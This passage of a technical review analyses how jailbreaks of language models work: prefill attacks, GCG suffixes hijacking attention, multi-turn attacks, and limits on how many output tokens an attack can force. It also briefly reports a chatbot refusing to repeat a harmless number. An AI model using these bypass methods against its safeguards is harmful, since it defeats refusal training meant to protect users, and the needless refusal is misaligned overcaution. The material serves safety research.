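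A weaker effect may still favour the start of the answer. In supervised training, the gradient on a token's raw score is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the token's probability. An unlikely first token with a probability of 0.001 therefore gets almost twice the gradient of a later token with a probability of 0.5. But a long refusal has many later tokens, and their combined effect could still matter.

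The limit on the learning rate also restricts the early tokens, which causes another problem. Suppose that raw scores at the first position respond to the weights about as strongly as those at later positions. If the limit is set to keep late probabilities within 0.01 of the base model's, no first-token probability can move by more than about 0.07. A change that small could not turn a compliant model into one that refuses. The theorem avoids this conflict only if the first positions are much more sensitive to the weights than the later ones, and its proof assumes that the model learns the early tokens successfully.

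There is also direct evidence that standard training affects later tokens. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), ordinary DPO lowered the log-probability of unsafe tokens at positions 20 to 100 by an average of 3.3, which reduces their probability by a factor of about 27, assuming natural logarithms. A staged version of DPO lowered it by 9.0.

The observation that models tend to continue what they have begun does not depend on the theorem. It also applies after the opening, since Lyu and colleagues found that an answer can change direction partway through and then continue in the new direction.

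### The argument from weakening gradients

Bach and colleagues argue that later tokens tend to follow the first ones because of how models learn sequences. They give two reasons but no derivation. First, later tokens depend on longer contexts, so their training signal travels farther and weakens along the way. Second, early tokens affect every later prediction, so the parameters responsible for them receive signals from many terms of the loss, while those responsible for a late token receive a signal only from that token's own term.

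The first reason fits older recurrent networks better than transformers, the design behind current language models. A recurrent network reads one token after another, so a signal from a late token has to pass back through every step in between to reach an earlier one. In a transformer, every position has its own loss term, and the signal from that term passes through the same number of layers at position 500 as at position 5. Attention also connects a late token directly to any earlier one.

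The second reason is partly right. The network uses its internal representations of earlier tokens to predict later ones, so errors in late predictions help train those representations. But the same weights are used at every position, so no parameters belong to early positions alone. A better representation of an early token also does not necessarily make the model more likely to refuse at that position.

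Both reasons would also apply to the original training on web text, so models should be worse at predicting later tokens, but Lyu and colleagues measured the opposite. Qi and colleagues extended the effect of training to later tokens by changing the examples, while keeping an ordinary loss and the same architecture. These results suggest that the main cause is the training text, together with how strongly an opening constrains what the base model writes next.

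### Newer models

The weakness persisted after Llama-2. *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine, 2026) evaluated 50 open-weight models from six providers in February 2026 and found that prefilled openings could draw harmful responses from all of them, although some reasoning models were more resistant.

Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025), in *Any-Depth Alignment*, measured how quickly refusals disappear. On a standard set of harmful requests, a 25-token harmful opening cut the refusal rate from nearly 100% to below 10%, including on OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss. Claude Sonnet 4 kept refusing for longer, but after 100 tokens it also refused less than 25% of the time. The researchers counted a refusal when the next 50 tokens contained a typical refusal phrase, so a model that produced useless text would count as not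 refusing. These figures therefore don't show how many answers were harmful.

The same study suggests that models continue harmful answers even though their internal activations contain information about the harm. Zhang and colleagues inserted the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn into the middle of an answer. Using the activations at that point, a linear classifier could tell harmful answers from harmless ones with over 99.5% accuracy. It was less accurate using the activations at the last token the model had written.

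The marker also changed the model's behaviour, which matters because a classifier can find information that the model doesn't use. When Claude Sonnet 4 continued from an inserted marker, it refused more than 95% of the time, even after 500 harmful tokens. This fits Qi and colleagues' account. Training had taught the model to refuse at the start of a turn, and the marker made the middle of an answer look like the start of a turn.

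In models from 2026, the opening of a response still helps predict whether the model will refuse. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (Howard, Su et al., 2026) describes a way to preserve refusals at high temperatures, tested on seven models, including versions of Qwen3.8 and Gemma 4. The program first decodes greedily and compares the text with a list of known refusal openings. If the text stops matching, usually within a few tokens, the program discards it and samples a new answer. Otherwise it returns the greedy refusal. At temperature 2.0, this preserved 98.3% of refusals, compared with 91.9% under ordinary sampling.

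Howard and colleagues also drew ten ordinary samples for each request that a model refused under greedy decoding. For 14.5% to 38.2% of these requests, depending on the model, at least one sample was a coherent answer that didn't refuse. Qi and colleagues had predicted this kind of failure, because random sampling will sometimes pick a first token that doesn't begin a refusal. However, an answer that doesn't refuse may still be harmless.

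Some models produce the opening that an attack targets but then don't give the answer it introduces. Gemma-2 often did this in the GCG attacks that Zhu and colleagues labelled by hand. They call this self-correction and suggest that newer models may have had deeper alignment training, perhaps on the prefixes that attackers commonly use. The protection did not carry over to other openings they tried, so these models may have learned to resist certain phrases rather than to recover in general.

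The design of the training also affects how far into an answer its effects reach. *SAVeR²* (2026) describes a method that trains models to reason about safety. After this training, the KL divergence from the base model stays high throughout the response on safety data and low on general data. This is the opposite of the 2024 pattern, but by Young's argument, high divergence late in an answer shows deep alignment only if the model is also more likely to return to a refusal after a harmful opening.

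In *ShallowDefend* (2026), the model writes an assessment of the request before it commits to a decision. The divergence is spread over the assessment, peaks around the token that states the decision, and then fades. When the researchers overwrote that token, the reply became safer or less safe to match the new token. The later text still follows an earlier commitment, but in this design the commitment comes after the first few tokens.

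## How attention carries the effect to later tokens

The explanations so far treat the opening as the cause of what follows it. Unlike prefilling, an attack with an adversarial input also keeps adversarial tokens in the context while the model writes the whole answer, so these tokens can continue to affect the answer after the opening is complete.

A suffix that makes the cooking chatbot announce a limerick can therefore affect the limerick itself in two ways. The model can attend to the suffix while writing the limerick (the *direct route*), and it can follow its own announcement (the *indirect route*).

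If the suffix affects later tokens only through the opening it produces, a model that has learned to recover from a bad opening should recover regardless of which input produced it. But if later tokens also attend to the suffix directly, the suffix may keep interfering with the recovery.

### Two groups of terms in one sum

Each attention layer contains several *heads*, and each head computes its own weighted sum over positions. Yin, Han and Li (2026), in *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*, write this sum out, leaving aside a normalisation step. Let i be the position from which the model predicts the next token. Sorting the terms by where the tokens come from gives

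$$\mathrm{Head}(x_i) = \underbrace{\sum_{j \in \text{adv}} A_{ij} W x_j}_{\text{adversarial tokens}} + \underbrace{\sum_{j \in \text{out},\, j \le i} A_{ij} W x_j}_{\text{answer so far}} + \sum_{j \in \text{rest}} A_{ij} W x_j$$

Here x_j is the list of numbers that represents token j, A_ij is the attention weight on it, and the matrix W determines what information the head passes on. The weights in each head add up to 1. The last sum covers the request, the developer's instructions and the *template tokens* that mark the speakers' turns.

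A large attention weight doesn't guarantee a large effect. If a head puts a weight of 0.6 on a token whose vector Wx_j has length 0.5, that token contributes a vector of length 0.3. A token with a weight of only 0.1 but a vector of length 5 contributes a vector of length 0.5.

The groups also match the two routes only roughly. In a model's upper layers, the representation of an output token already includes information gathered from the suffix in lower layers. Some of the suffix's influence therefore arrives through the second group, even though it doesn't depend on which words the model wrote. The template tokens just before the answer can pass on information from the suffix in the same way. To find out how much depends on the words of the opening, an experimenter has to change something and see how the answer changes.

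### Interventions that separate the routes

One way is to control the opening and the suffix independently. The experimenter writes the opening in every case and lets the chatbot continue. With invented numbers, the share of answers that contain a limerick might be:

| | Opening announces a limerick | Opening apologises |
|---|---|---|
| Suffix present | 60% | 5% |
| Suffix absent | 10% | 0% |

The announcement alone raises the rate from 0% to 10% by the indirect route, and the suffix alone raises it to 5% by the direct route. Together they raise it to 60%. The extra 45 points appear only when both are present, and there is no single correct way to divide them between the routes.

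Researchers have often tested the bottom-left case, because it is ordinary prefilling. Qi and colleagues' results show that the indirect route can be enough by itself, though it often is not. Researchers have replaced early output tokens less often. In *ShallowDefend*, overwriting the token containing the model's decision changed the rest of the reply, but the experiment did not compare the two routes under a suffix attack. No published study appears to have run all four cases with the same requests and judge.

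Another intervention blocks attention without changing the text, by setting A_ij to zero wherever j is an adversarial token. Doing this only after the opening would test whether the continuation still depends on direct access to the suffix. Some influence would remain, because the model attended to the suffix when it computed the template tokens and the opening. Comparing the result with prefilling, where the suffix was never present, would show how much of the suffix's influence those positions had carried forward.

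In *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) blocked the template tokens and the opening of the response from attending to the suffix. No one seems to have tested blocking only the continuation from attending to it.

### The tokens just before the answer

In their main result, Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif found that GCG attacks failed when they blocked the flow of information from the GCG suffixes to the last template tokens, which come between the user's message and the answer. The model predicts the first word of its answer from the last of these tokens. The result held when they forced various dummy tokens at the start of the answer. In the opposite test, they let the attack act only through the representations at these template tokens, and this was enough to get past the refusal training.

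This flow is therefore critical to the attack, but the experiments don't show how the effect reaches the later tokens. A word in the middle of the answer could depend on the opening that the template tokens helped produce, or the model could attend directly to the altered template tokens, which remain in the context.

To measure how strongly a suffix controls a template token, the researchers add up the vectors that the suffix contributes there and take the dot product with the attention layer's output. This *dominance score* is high if the suffix's contribution is large and points in the same direction as the total. It avoids the problem with raw weights because it includes the vectors they multiply. GCG suffixes had unusually high scores compared with random words, a trivia sentence or an instruction to open with a French greeting. In successful attacks, the request's contribution was also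 much weaker than usual. The researchers call this pattern *hijacking*.

GCG suffixes vary in how many requests they work on, from one to many. For 350 suffixes on Gemma 2, the dominance score in one of the later middle layers had a rank correlation of 0.55 with the share of requests on which the suffix worked. For 100 suffixes on Qwen2.5, the correlation was 0.62. Scores in the first and last layers showed no such relationship. A correlation of 0.55 accounts for only about 30% of the variation in rank, so suffixes with similar scores can differ greatly in how widely they work.

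When the researchers repeated the analysis using only attempts that the model had refused, the suffixes that worked on more requests in other attempts still had higher dominance scores. The score therefore reflects something about the suffix that is present even when the attack fails.

The stronger evidence comes from weakening the attention links from the user's message to the template tokens. The researchers selected the 1% of these links with the highest attention weights and reduced them to a tenth of their strength. They tested this on 1,500 attack prompts for each model, chosen so that 60% originally succeeded. The success rate fell to 9.3% on Gemma 2, 16.3% on Qwen2.5 and 23.7% on Llama 3.1. Scores on two tests of general ability fell by 0.6 to 2.2 points. However, the suffixes came from searches against the unprotected models, and a search against the protected ones might find suffixes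 that use other links.

Yin and colleagues measured how much individual attention heads in two Llama models contributed to the *refusal direction*, a direction in the model's activations that separates requests it refuses from harmless ones. During successful attacks, some heads in early layers contributed much less to this direction than they did for the same requests without an attack, while some heads in the middle layers contributed more. The researchers then broke the contributions down by token and traced the drop in the early heads to the attack's own tokens. The attack had thus suppressed part of the refusal signal but left other signs of harm in place, which fits Zhang and colleagues' finding that a classifier can still detect harm inside a model that is complying.

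The researchers then suppressed eight of the early heads without an attack, and the share of requests that the model answered rose from 0% to over 95%. They note that this is one sufficient way to bypass refusal, and that real attacks may use others. Their sample was also selective. Of roughly 10,000 attack attempts, only 378 on Llama-2 and 176 on Llama-3 formed usable pairs, in which the model refused the plain request but answered the attacked one. The measurements come from the end of the user's message, so they explain how the answer starts better than how it continues.

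*Attention sinks*, tokens that receive a disproportionate share of attention from later tokens, could extend a suffix's influence further. They are often the first token of the text or a punctuation mark. *LLM Jailbreaks Exploit Attention Sinks* reports that tokens in adversarial suffixes tend to become sinks. Amplifying their influence raised attack success by up to 276%, and weakening it reduced success by up to 84%. These are relative changes, so a 276% rise would take a success rate from 10% to 37.6%. Because the experiments changed the sinks' influence directly, the result supports a causal role. But an overall success rate doesn't show whether the sinks mattered for the opening, the continuation or both.

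### When attention and success rise together

In *AttnGCG*, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2024) make the most direct attempt to explain why an answer turns back into a refusal. They observed that a model attacked with GCG could write the target prefix and then decline in the next sentence. Across seven models, GCG succeeded on 74.1% of requests when measured by a test that looks for refusal phrases in the first few tokens, but on 64.3% when GPT-4 judged whether the response met the request. For Gemma-7B the figures were 90% and 63%. The gap between the two measures includes these later refusals as well as incomplete and irrelevant answers.

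Wang and colleagues suggested that such attacks fail because the model still pays too much attention to the request and the developer's instructions. They measured attention in the last layer, from the k tokens of the target prefix to the tokens of the suffix, and took the average:

$$s_{\text{adv}} = \frac{1}{k\,|\text{adv}|} \sum_{i=1}^{k} \sum_{j \in \text{adv}} A_{ij}$$

On Llama-2-7B-Chat, the attention score on the suffix and the attack's success rate both rose during the GCG search, while attention to the request and the instructions generally fell. The researchers describe the correlation between attention on the suffix and success as strong.

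The correlation between attention on the suffix and attack success should be read cautiously, because anything that changes steadily during a search will correlate with success, including the prefix loss that the search is lowering. Attention weights also add up to 1, so more attention on the suffix means less on something else. Finally, the score covers only the tokens of the target prefix, so if a refusal begins after the prefix, the score does not measure attention at that point.

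In their own comparison of attacks, less attention to the request did not always go with a higher success rate. Average attention per token of the request was 0.046 with GCG and 0.012 with AutoDAN, an attack that writes readable text. Yet GCG succeeded on 48% of requests and AutoDAN on 35%, as judged by GPT-4. The researchers explain that a model that attends too little to the request may produce something unrelated to it.

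Adding the attention score to the search objective raised the average success rate from 64.3% to 70.6%. The score can therefore guide a search, but the new suffixes may differ from the old ones in other ways, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of attention. These suffixes barely transferred to models that were newer at the time. On Gemini 1.5 Flash, their average success rate was 1%, compared with 0.5% for ordinary GCG.

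A later attack seems to contradict the simple version of the theory. *Attention Eclipse* (2025) raised GCG's success rate on Llama-2-7B-Chat from 67.9% to 91.2% by strengthening attention between some parts of the prompt and weakening it between others. According to *Attention Is Where You Attack* (2026), the weakened links were those to the adversarial suffix. If attacks can improve both when attention to the suffix rises and when it falls, the total amount of that attention cannot determine success. Which heads attend to the suffix, and from which positions, may matter more.

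### Where the adversarial tokens sit

Most of this work places the adversarial tokens after the request. *Beyond Suffixes* (Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan, 2026) tested GCG with the tokens either before or after it, using 100 harmful requests and GPT-4 as the judge.

| Model | Tokens before the request | Tokens after the request |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 7B | 10% | 11% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60% | 45% |
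| Mistral-7B | 71% | 94% |
| Llama-2-7B | 35% | 40% |
| Vicuna-7B | 83% | 91% |

Neither position was consistently better. Eddoubi and colleagues also moved finished strings to the other side of the request without optimising them again, and counted an attack as successful if either placement worked. Suffixes optimised on Llama-2 succeeded against Vicuna for 24% of requests in their original position and for 73% when success in either position counted. Some increase is unsurprising because a second attempt can only add successes, but for 49 of the 100 requests the string worked only in front of the request. Testing a single position can therefore make a model look much safer than it is.

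The researchers then measured attention from the target prefix, much as Wang and colleagues had, but in every layer. When the adversarial tokens came after the request, the later layers attended more to them in successful attacks, as in earlier work. When they came before the request, attacks succeeded even though most layers attended mainly to the request and only the earlier layers attended more to the adversarial tokens.

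Causal attention is a possible explanation, because only tokens placed before a request can change how the model represents it. The answer might then attend mostly to the request and still be affected by the adversarial tokens through the request's changed representation. Blocking attention from the request to the adversarial tokens would test this explanation. Whatever the explanation, low attention on the adversarial tokens doesn't mean they had little influence.

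### Attention to the model's own words

The indirect route can also extend over several turns of a conversation, since each reply becomes part of the input for the next. In *Multi-Turn Jailbreaking Large Language Models via Attention Shifting*, Du, Mo and colleagues tested 100 conversations on Llama-2-7B-Chat, each with five questions that moved gradually from a harmless topic to a harmful request. By manual evaluation, 22 succeeded.

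Du and colleagues averaged the attention weights over all layers and heads while the model wrote its final answer. The questions in the middle of the conversation received almost no attention, but the model's replies to them received more. In conversations where the attack succeeded, the model attended significantly less to the final question than in those where it failed (p = 4.38 × 10⁻⁷). They suggest that attention shifted from the harmful words to the conversation's history, until too little remained for the model to recognise the harm.

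The method could produce part of this pattern by itself, because it adds up the attention on all the words in a turn, so long turns tend to score higher. A 200-word reply with a weight of 0.001 per word scores 0.2, while a 20-word question with a weight of 0.005 per word scores 0.1, although each of its words received five times as much attention. Replies are usually longer than questions. If the model also gave longer replies in the successful conversations, those replies would have taken up more of the total attention and left less for the final question.

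The small p-value rules out chance but not this kind of explanation. The study also cannot compare the two routes within an answer, because it excluded attention to the tokens of the answer being written. In a separate intervention, the researchers fabricated the earlier questions and replies, which made harmful answers more likely. This supports the idea that the content of the history matters, whether or not the amount of attention explains why.

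*Effectively Controlling Reasoning Models through Thinking Intervention* (2025) uses the same effect to make models safer. It compares putting a short statement about being a safe assistant in the prompt with putting it at the start of the model's own reasoning. The statement made the model safer when it was in the reasoning, and later reasoning tokens attended to it considerably more there. The improvement is experimental evidence that early output tokens influence later ones. The attention maps are weaker evidence about the mechanism, because the statement in the reasoning was also closer to the later tokens and written in the first person.

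In *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal*, Deng, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared answers when the same phrase stood at the end of the user's message and when it stood at the start of the model's answer. The second placement produced far more harmful answers. To find the attention heads responsible, they copied one head's activation at a time between the two runs and measured the change in the output. Their formula doesn't match their description of the copying. Taken literally, it gives the highest score to a head that makes no difference, so they probably described the copying in the wrong direction.

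Deng and colleagues' next experiment, which is easier to interpret, switched off each candidate head in turn. They called it a *safety head* if harmful answers became more common and a *continuation head* if they became rarer. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, on one set of requests, amplifying three safety heads lowered the attack success rate from 16.0% to 4.4%, while amplifying three continuation heads raised it to 64.2%. Both kinds of head therefore affect the outcome. But answers were limited to 32 tokens, so the result applies to the beginning of an answer. It also doesn't establish that the continuation heads work by attending to the opening.

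### What an intervention can establish

Interventions are better evidence than attention scores, but they also need controls. *Auditing CoT Answer-Hijack Patches* (Tai, 2026) demonstrates this with harmless arithmetic. Misleading examples or puzzles in the prompt made two small models wrongly answer problems they could otherwise solve. Tai then replaced one layer's internal state at the first output token with the state from a run without the misleading text. In the puzzle condition, this restored the correct answer in 47% of cases on Qwen2.5-7B and 39% on Llama-3-8B.

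In both puzzle conditions, random numbers of a similar size worked about as well as the restored clean state. The replacement had apparently disrupted the path to the wrong answer without supplying anything specific about the right one. In another condition, the clean state seemed to have an advantage, though that result came from a single run. Tai proves that testing only the clean state can't distinguish restoring lost information from disrupting the wrong answer, however carefully the experimenter chooses the layer.

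If an attack fails when an experimenter weakens the attention links from its suffix, those links may have carried something specific to the attack, or the model may refuse whenever its processing is disturbed. Weakening the same number of randomly chosen links would help distinguish these explanations.

An attention head can matter for safety even if removing it does little damage. *Attention Is Where You Attack* reports that removing certain safety-related heads did little damage, while redirecting their attention to the wrong tokens made the model vulnerable. Other heads may be able to compensate for a missing head, but not for one that passes on the wrong information.

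## How many output tokens an input can dictate, and tasks where a few are enough

An attacker who targets only the first tokens leaves most of the answer to the model. The attacker can instead dictate every token, but this works only up to a certain length. In some tasks, however, the attacker wants only the first token or two.

### Counting inputs and outputs

*Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations* (Fort, 2023) treats a language model as a classifier with one class for every possible continuation. If the vocabulary has V tokens, there are V^t continuations of t tokens. Standard image classifiers have 10 to 21,000 classes. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 has 50,000 classes for the next token alone and 2.5 billion for the next two.

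Suppose the input has s tokens and the attacker controls a of them. The attacker can then choose among V^a inputs. Under greedy decoding each input leads to one continuation, so the share of continuations within reach is at most

$$\frac{V^a}{V^t} = V^{a-t}$$

An attacker who controls ten input tokens can reach at most one in 50,000 of the possible eleven-token outputs. The attacker therefore can't dictate arbitrary strings longer than their own text, but may still be able to produce a particular long string, especially if the model tends to write it anyway. The true limit is lower than this ceiling because many inputs lead to the same output.

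### Attacks on activations

Fort's main experiments gave the attacker far more control than choosing tokens would. A model first replaces each input token with a vector of d numbers, its *activations*, and Fort let the attacker change these vectors directly. This can happen in practice when a system feeds images or retrieved documents to the model as vectors. In the smallest model of the Pythia family, d is 512 and each number has 16 bits, so one vector holds 8,192 bits, compared with about 15.6 bits for a choice of one token from 50,000.

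Each experiment used a random context and a random target string. After 300 steps of gradient-based optimisation, Fort counted the share of target tokens that the model predicted correctly. The share fell as targets grew longer, and Fort defined t_max, the largest controllable length, as the length at which it reached 50%. This length grew roughly in proportion to the number of vectors the attacker controlled:

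$$t_{\max} = \kappa a$$

The *attack multiplier* κ is the number of output tokens an attacker can dictate by controlling one vector. The published version, *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations and Tokens* (Fort, 2025), reports a fitted value of about 119 for Pythia-1.4B.

| Controlled vectors | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured t_max | 124 | 262 | 403 | 511 | 910 |
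| Predicted with κ = 119 | 119 | 238 | 357 | 476 | 952 |

One change to the vectors can also dictate a different target in each of several contexts, but its capacity is then divided among them. A single vector that had to work in eight contexts could dictate only about 17 tokens in each.

To explain why κ varies between models, Fort supposes that it takes χ bits of input to control one bit of output. If each number in a vector has p bits, then

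$$\kappa = \frac{d\,p}{\chi \log_2 V}$$

If χ is the same for every model, κ should grow in proportion to d. Across five Pythia models whose sizes differed by a factor of 40, χ stayed between 15 and 25, which supports this. But Pythia-2.8B had a lower κ than Pythia-1.4B despite its wider vectors, and Microsoft's Phi-1 had a χ of 49. The largest model tested had only 2.8 billion parameters.

The 50% threshold also makes t_max longer than any string the model would reliably write. Fort scored the targets by teacher forcing, which supplies the correct earlier tokens at each step. A model generating its own text would diverge from the target at its first mistake, and at t_max half of the tokens are mistakes. Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) required 99% of tokens to be correct in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, and Llama-3.1-8B still reproduced 1,568 tokens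 from a book with a single trained vector in front of the text.

An adversarial input might also affect late parts of an answer directly, since it can control distant tokens. On Pythia-70M, Fort placed random tokens between the altered vectors and the target. Up to 100 of them made no visible difference. With 2,000, one vector could still dictate about eight tokens, compared with 24 at close range.

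### Attacks on tokens

An attacker who can only choose tokens has much less control. Fort tested this on Pythia-70M with random contexts of 40 tokens. The search tried every token in the vocabulary at the first position, kept the best one and moved on to the next. Forcing one random target token took about 11.7 attack tokens, two took 16.7, and four took 33.4. Fort's combined estimate of the multiplier is 0.12 output tokens per attack token, or about eight attack tokens for each output token.

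The fitted laws show how large the difference is. Suppose an attacker wants Pythia-70M to produce 100 random tokens. With κ = 24.2 for activations, this takes

$$a = \frac{100}{24.2} \approx 4.1$$

controlled vectors, and Fort's measured t_max for four vectors was indeed 103. With a multiplier of 0.12, the same target would take about 830 attack tokens. The second figure is an extrapolation far beyond the four-token targets that Fort tested.

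Token attacks were more efficient per bit of input, needing about 8 bits to control one bit of output, compared with 22 for activation attacks. Activation attacks can control more output tokens because an activation vector holds about 500 times as many bits as a choice of token.

The rate of eight to one also depends on the search, which never changed a token after choosing it. Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Magic Word?*, used stronger searches, including GCG, on larger models from the Falcon and Llama families. For passages from Wikipedia, they searched for a prompt of at most ten tokens that would make the actual next token the model's top prediction. They succeeded at least 97% of the time, and at least 85% of the time when the target was instead drawn from the model's 75 most likely tokens. In some cases, four tokens or fewer turned one of the least likely tokens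 into the most likely one.

Bhargava and colleagues also prove an upper limit on what a prompt can make a single attention head output. According to the review *When control meets large language models* (2026), this limit grows linearly with the number of control tokens, much like Fort's law. But the theorem covers only one component of the network, so it doesn't establish how many tokens a prompt can make a whole model write.

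### Why an opening costs less than a whole answer

A model with a vocabulary of V tokens has V^100 possible 100-token outputs. An attacker who wants one exact output can accept only one of these. If the attacker only needs a specific three-token opening, the other 97 tokens can be anything, so V^97 outputs are acceptable, or one in V^3.

Small uncertainty in each token also compounds over a long target. If an input gives each target token a probability of 0.95, sampling produces a three-token opening 86% of the time but an exact 100-token answer only 0.6% of the time.

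The number of tokens an input can dictate also depends on how predictable the text is. When Kuratov and colleagues replaced book text with random words, the longest string that one vector could encode for Llama-3.1-8B fell from 1,568 tokens to 792. They also compared how much the vector lowered the text's total loss, which is the same sum as the prefix loss but taken over the whole text. The reduction was about 4,900 for books and 4,500 for random words, so the vector supplied about the same amount of information in both cases. With the books, the model could predict much of the rest from its knowledge of English.

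The experiment did not test attacks with tokens, but if the same holds for them, the difficulty of an attack depends mainly on the words that the model would not have written anyway. Suppose the cooking chatbot has announced a limerick, and the attacker wants one particular limerick of 60 tokens. If the chatbot gives each token of that limerick a probability of one quarter, the limerick adds 83 to the loss. The greeting "Good morning!" had a total loss of only 8.5. An attacker who would accept any limerick can avoid the extra 83, provided that the chatbot writes one after announcing it.

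### Dictating an exact string

Sometimes an attacker needs the model to output an exact string, such as a web address that the attacker wants a user to click. Geiping, Stein and colleagues (2024), in *Coercing LLMs to Do and Reveal (Almost) Anything*, used GCG to make Llama-2-7B-Chat produce such strings. The loss is the usual one, but the target contains the entire output the attacker wants.

In the simplest case, a user asked the model to repeat a long random number, and it refused on the grounds that the digits might be harmful. With 256 attack tokens in the input, the model produced the number every time.

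Geiping and colleagues then varied the lengths of the attack and the target. They scored each attack by how much of the target appeared in the model's answers, averaged over 50 samples.

| Attack tokens | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target of 4 tokens | 61% | 82% | 83% | 89% |
| Target of 8 tokens | 16% | 45% | 69% | 88% |

The longer target needed about twice as many attack tokens to pass the halfway mark. This is consistent with a linear law, though the results are noisy. The researchers think the attack may have to grow faster than the target, and that a better search could change the relationship.

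The attacks needed about five input tokens per digit to reproduce half of the eight-digit target. The number of possible strings cannot explain why they needed so many, because each digit is one of only ten options and so carries 3.3 bits, compared with about 15 for an arbitrary token from Llama-2's vocabulary. The chatbot's training to begin with ordinary sentences may explain some of the difficulty, and an imperfect search may explain some of the rest.

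An attack that aims for an exact string succeeds once the model writes that string, but the text that follows can still affect the user. Geiping and colleagues saw models write a forced rude phrase and then object to it. If a model added a warning after a forced web address, the attack would still count as a success, although fewer people might click the link.

In another of their experiments, they wanted the model to waste computing power by writing extremely long answers, so they set the target string to a short greeting repeated many times. The average response grew from 128 tokens to 6,019. The model soon switched from repeating the greeting to writing gibberish, but it kept going. As with an agreeing opening, the attack produced an effect that its loss did not measure.

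### When a label is the whole answer

A program that sorts film reviews may need only one word from the model, "positive" or "negative". One way to set this up is *in-context learning*, where the prompt contains a few labelled reviews and the model infers the task from them. *Hijacking Large Language Models via Adversarial In-Context Learning* (Zhou, Qiang and colleagues, 2023) studies an attacker who adds a few tokens to each labelled example but can't change the review that the model has to classify. The attacker wants the answer to be "positive" whatever the review says. The search for these tokens minimises the prefix loss with the label as the whole target. The attack succeeds exactly when the model writes that label, so the chance of success equals the probability of the target and doesn't depend on any later output.

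With eight labelled examples in the prompt, the attack reduced Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on negative reviews from 81.0% to zero on one dataset and from 91.4% to zero on another. With two examples, accuracy fell only from 86.0% to 73.4% and from 91.9% to 87.8%. Eight examples give the attacker more places to add tokens. But choosing between two labels takes only one bit, so a shortage of possible inputs can't explain the weak results with two examples.

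Adding clean examples partly undid the attack. On OPT-6.7B, an older model, the attack had cut accuracy on negative reviews from 93.8% to 2.0%. Placing clean examples before the altered ones raised it to 56.0%.

### Ending the output at once

The shortest possible target is the single token that ends a model's output. Geiping and colleagues found 16-token strings that, whatever text came before them, made Llama-2-7B-Chat end its reply immediately, so the user would see an empty answer.

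The same attack works on speech recognition. Whisper, a family of speech models from OpenAI, converts a recording into a transcript one token at a time and stops when it writes an end-of-text token. Raina, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Muting Whisper*, looked for a short sound that would silence the model when played before any recording. Let z be the sound, x⁽ⁱ⁾ the i-th training recording and ⊕ the joining of two sounds. Their objective is to maximise

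$$\sum_i \log P\big(y_1 = \text{end} \mid z \oplus x^{(i)}\big)$$

The sound lasted 0.64 seconds, and its amplitude could not exceed 0.02, which kept it quieter than normal speech. On eight Whisper models, it produced empty transcripts for between 97.8% and 99.7% of new recordings. A random sound of the same length had no effect. The attack failed mostly on longer recordings, and even then it removed much of the transcript. On one medium-sized model, transcripts of the recordings where it failed shrank from 43 words to 25 on average.

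Wong and Shen (2025), in *Whisper Smarter, not Harder*, asked whether the sound could be harder to notice if the model were allowed to write a few words before stopping. Their partial-suppression objective covers the first δ tokens of each transcript:

$$\sum_i \frac{1}{T_i}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i} \log P\big(y_t = \text{end} \mid z \oplus x^{(i)},\, y^{(i)}_{<t}\big), \qquad T_i = \min(\delta, |y^{(i)}|)$$

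Here |y⁽ⁱ⁾| is the length of the transcript. Wong and Shen describe this as rewarding an end within δ tokens, but the formula averages the log-probabilities, so it rewards a high chance of ending at every one of the first δ positions, when one would be enough. Suppose δ is 3 and the chances of ending at the three positions are 0.9, 0.001 and 0.001. The model then stops in time just over 90% of the time, and the average loss is 4.6. If all three chances are 0.3, the average loss is lower, at 1.2, even though the model stops in time only 66% of the time.

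The partial-suppression objective allowed a shorter sound on tiny.en, Whisper's smallest English model. With a 0.3-second sound, training for partial suppression gave empty transcripts for 87.6% of recordings, compared with 37.6% for training for complete suppression. The partial objective was better even at complete suppression, perhaps because it was easier to optimise.

The evidence that partial suppression allows a quieter sound is weaker. Wong and Shen conclude that it lets the amplitude limit fall from about 0.0025 to 0.00125, because the transcripts still contained many errors at the lower limit. But they did not report errors for complete suppression at that limit, and partial suppression did no better on the measures they reported for both methods. At 0.0025, partial suppression emptied 43.2% of transcripts, compared with 74.2% for complete suppression. Most of the gain came from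 testing smaller settings with the original objective, which still worked well on both models at an amplitude of 0.005 and a length of 0.4 seconds.

On the larger small.en model, partial suppression had little effect, and Wong and Shen say the training did not converge. But their final comparison reports that 99.5% of this model's transcripts were empty and that their average length was 123 words, which can't both be right. Most of the results come from single runs, so the gain on tiny.en needs to be replicated.

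### Why images gave so much control

Carlini and colleagues also succeeded with targets of one to three tokens when they attacked models that read images as well as text. They optimised an image to make the model begin its reply with a toxic phrase. The attack worked every time on all four models they tested, whereas their text attacks on Vicuna had mostly failed.

The main reason is that pixel values, unlike tokens, are nearly continuous. The attacker can compute how the loss changes with every pixel, adjust them all slightly, and repeat until the target becomes the most likely opening. The models also convert the image into vectors and process them alongside the text tokens' vectors, so an image gives the attacker a form of the control that Fort studied.

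The necessary changes were small but varied with the model's design. The average distortion, measured as the overall distance between the original and altered images, was 0.86 for LLaVA and between 2.5 and 3.9 for the other three models.

Images also offer far more possible inputs than text, but the text attacks by Carlini and colleagues probably failed because of the search method, not a shortage of possible inputs. A target of three tokens from Vicuna's vocabulary of 32,000 takes 45 bits to specify, and the 30 tokens allowed in those attacks hold about 450 bits, ten times as many. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels holds about 1.2 million bits, from about 150,000 numbers at the usual eight bits each. GCG's later success with text attacks on Vicuna fits this explanation.

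## Choosing the target words and how many of them to count

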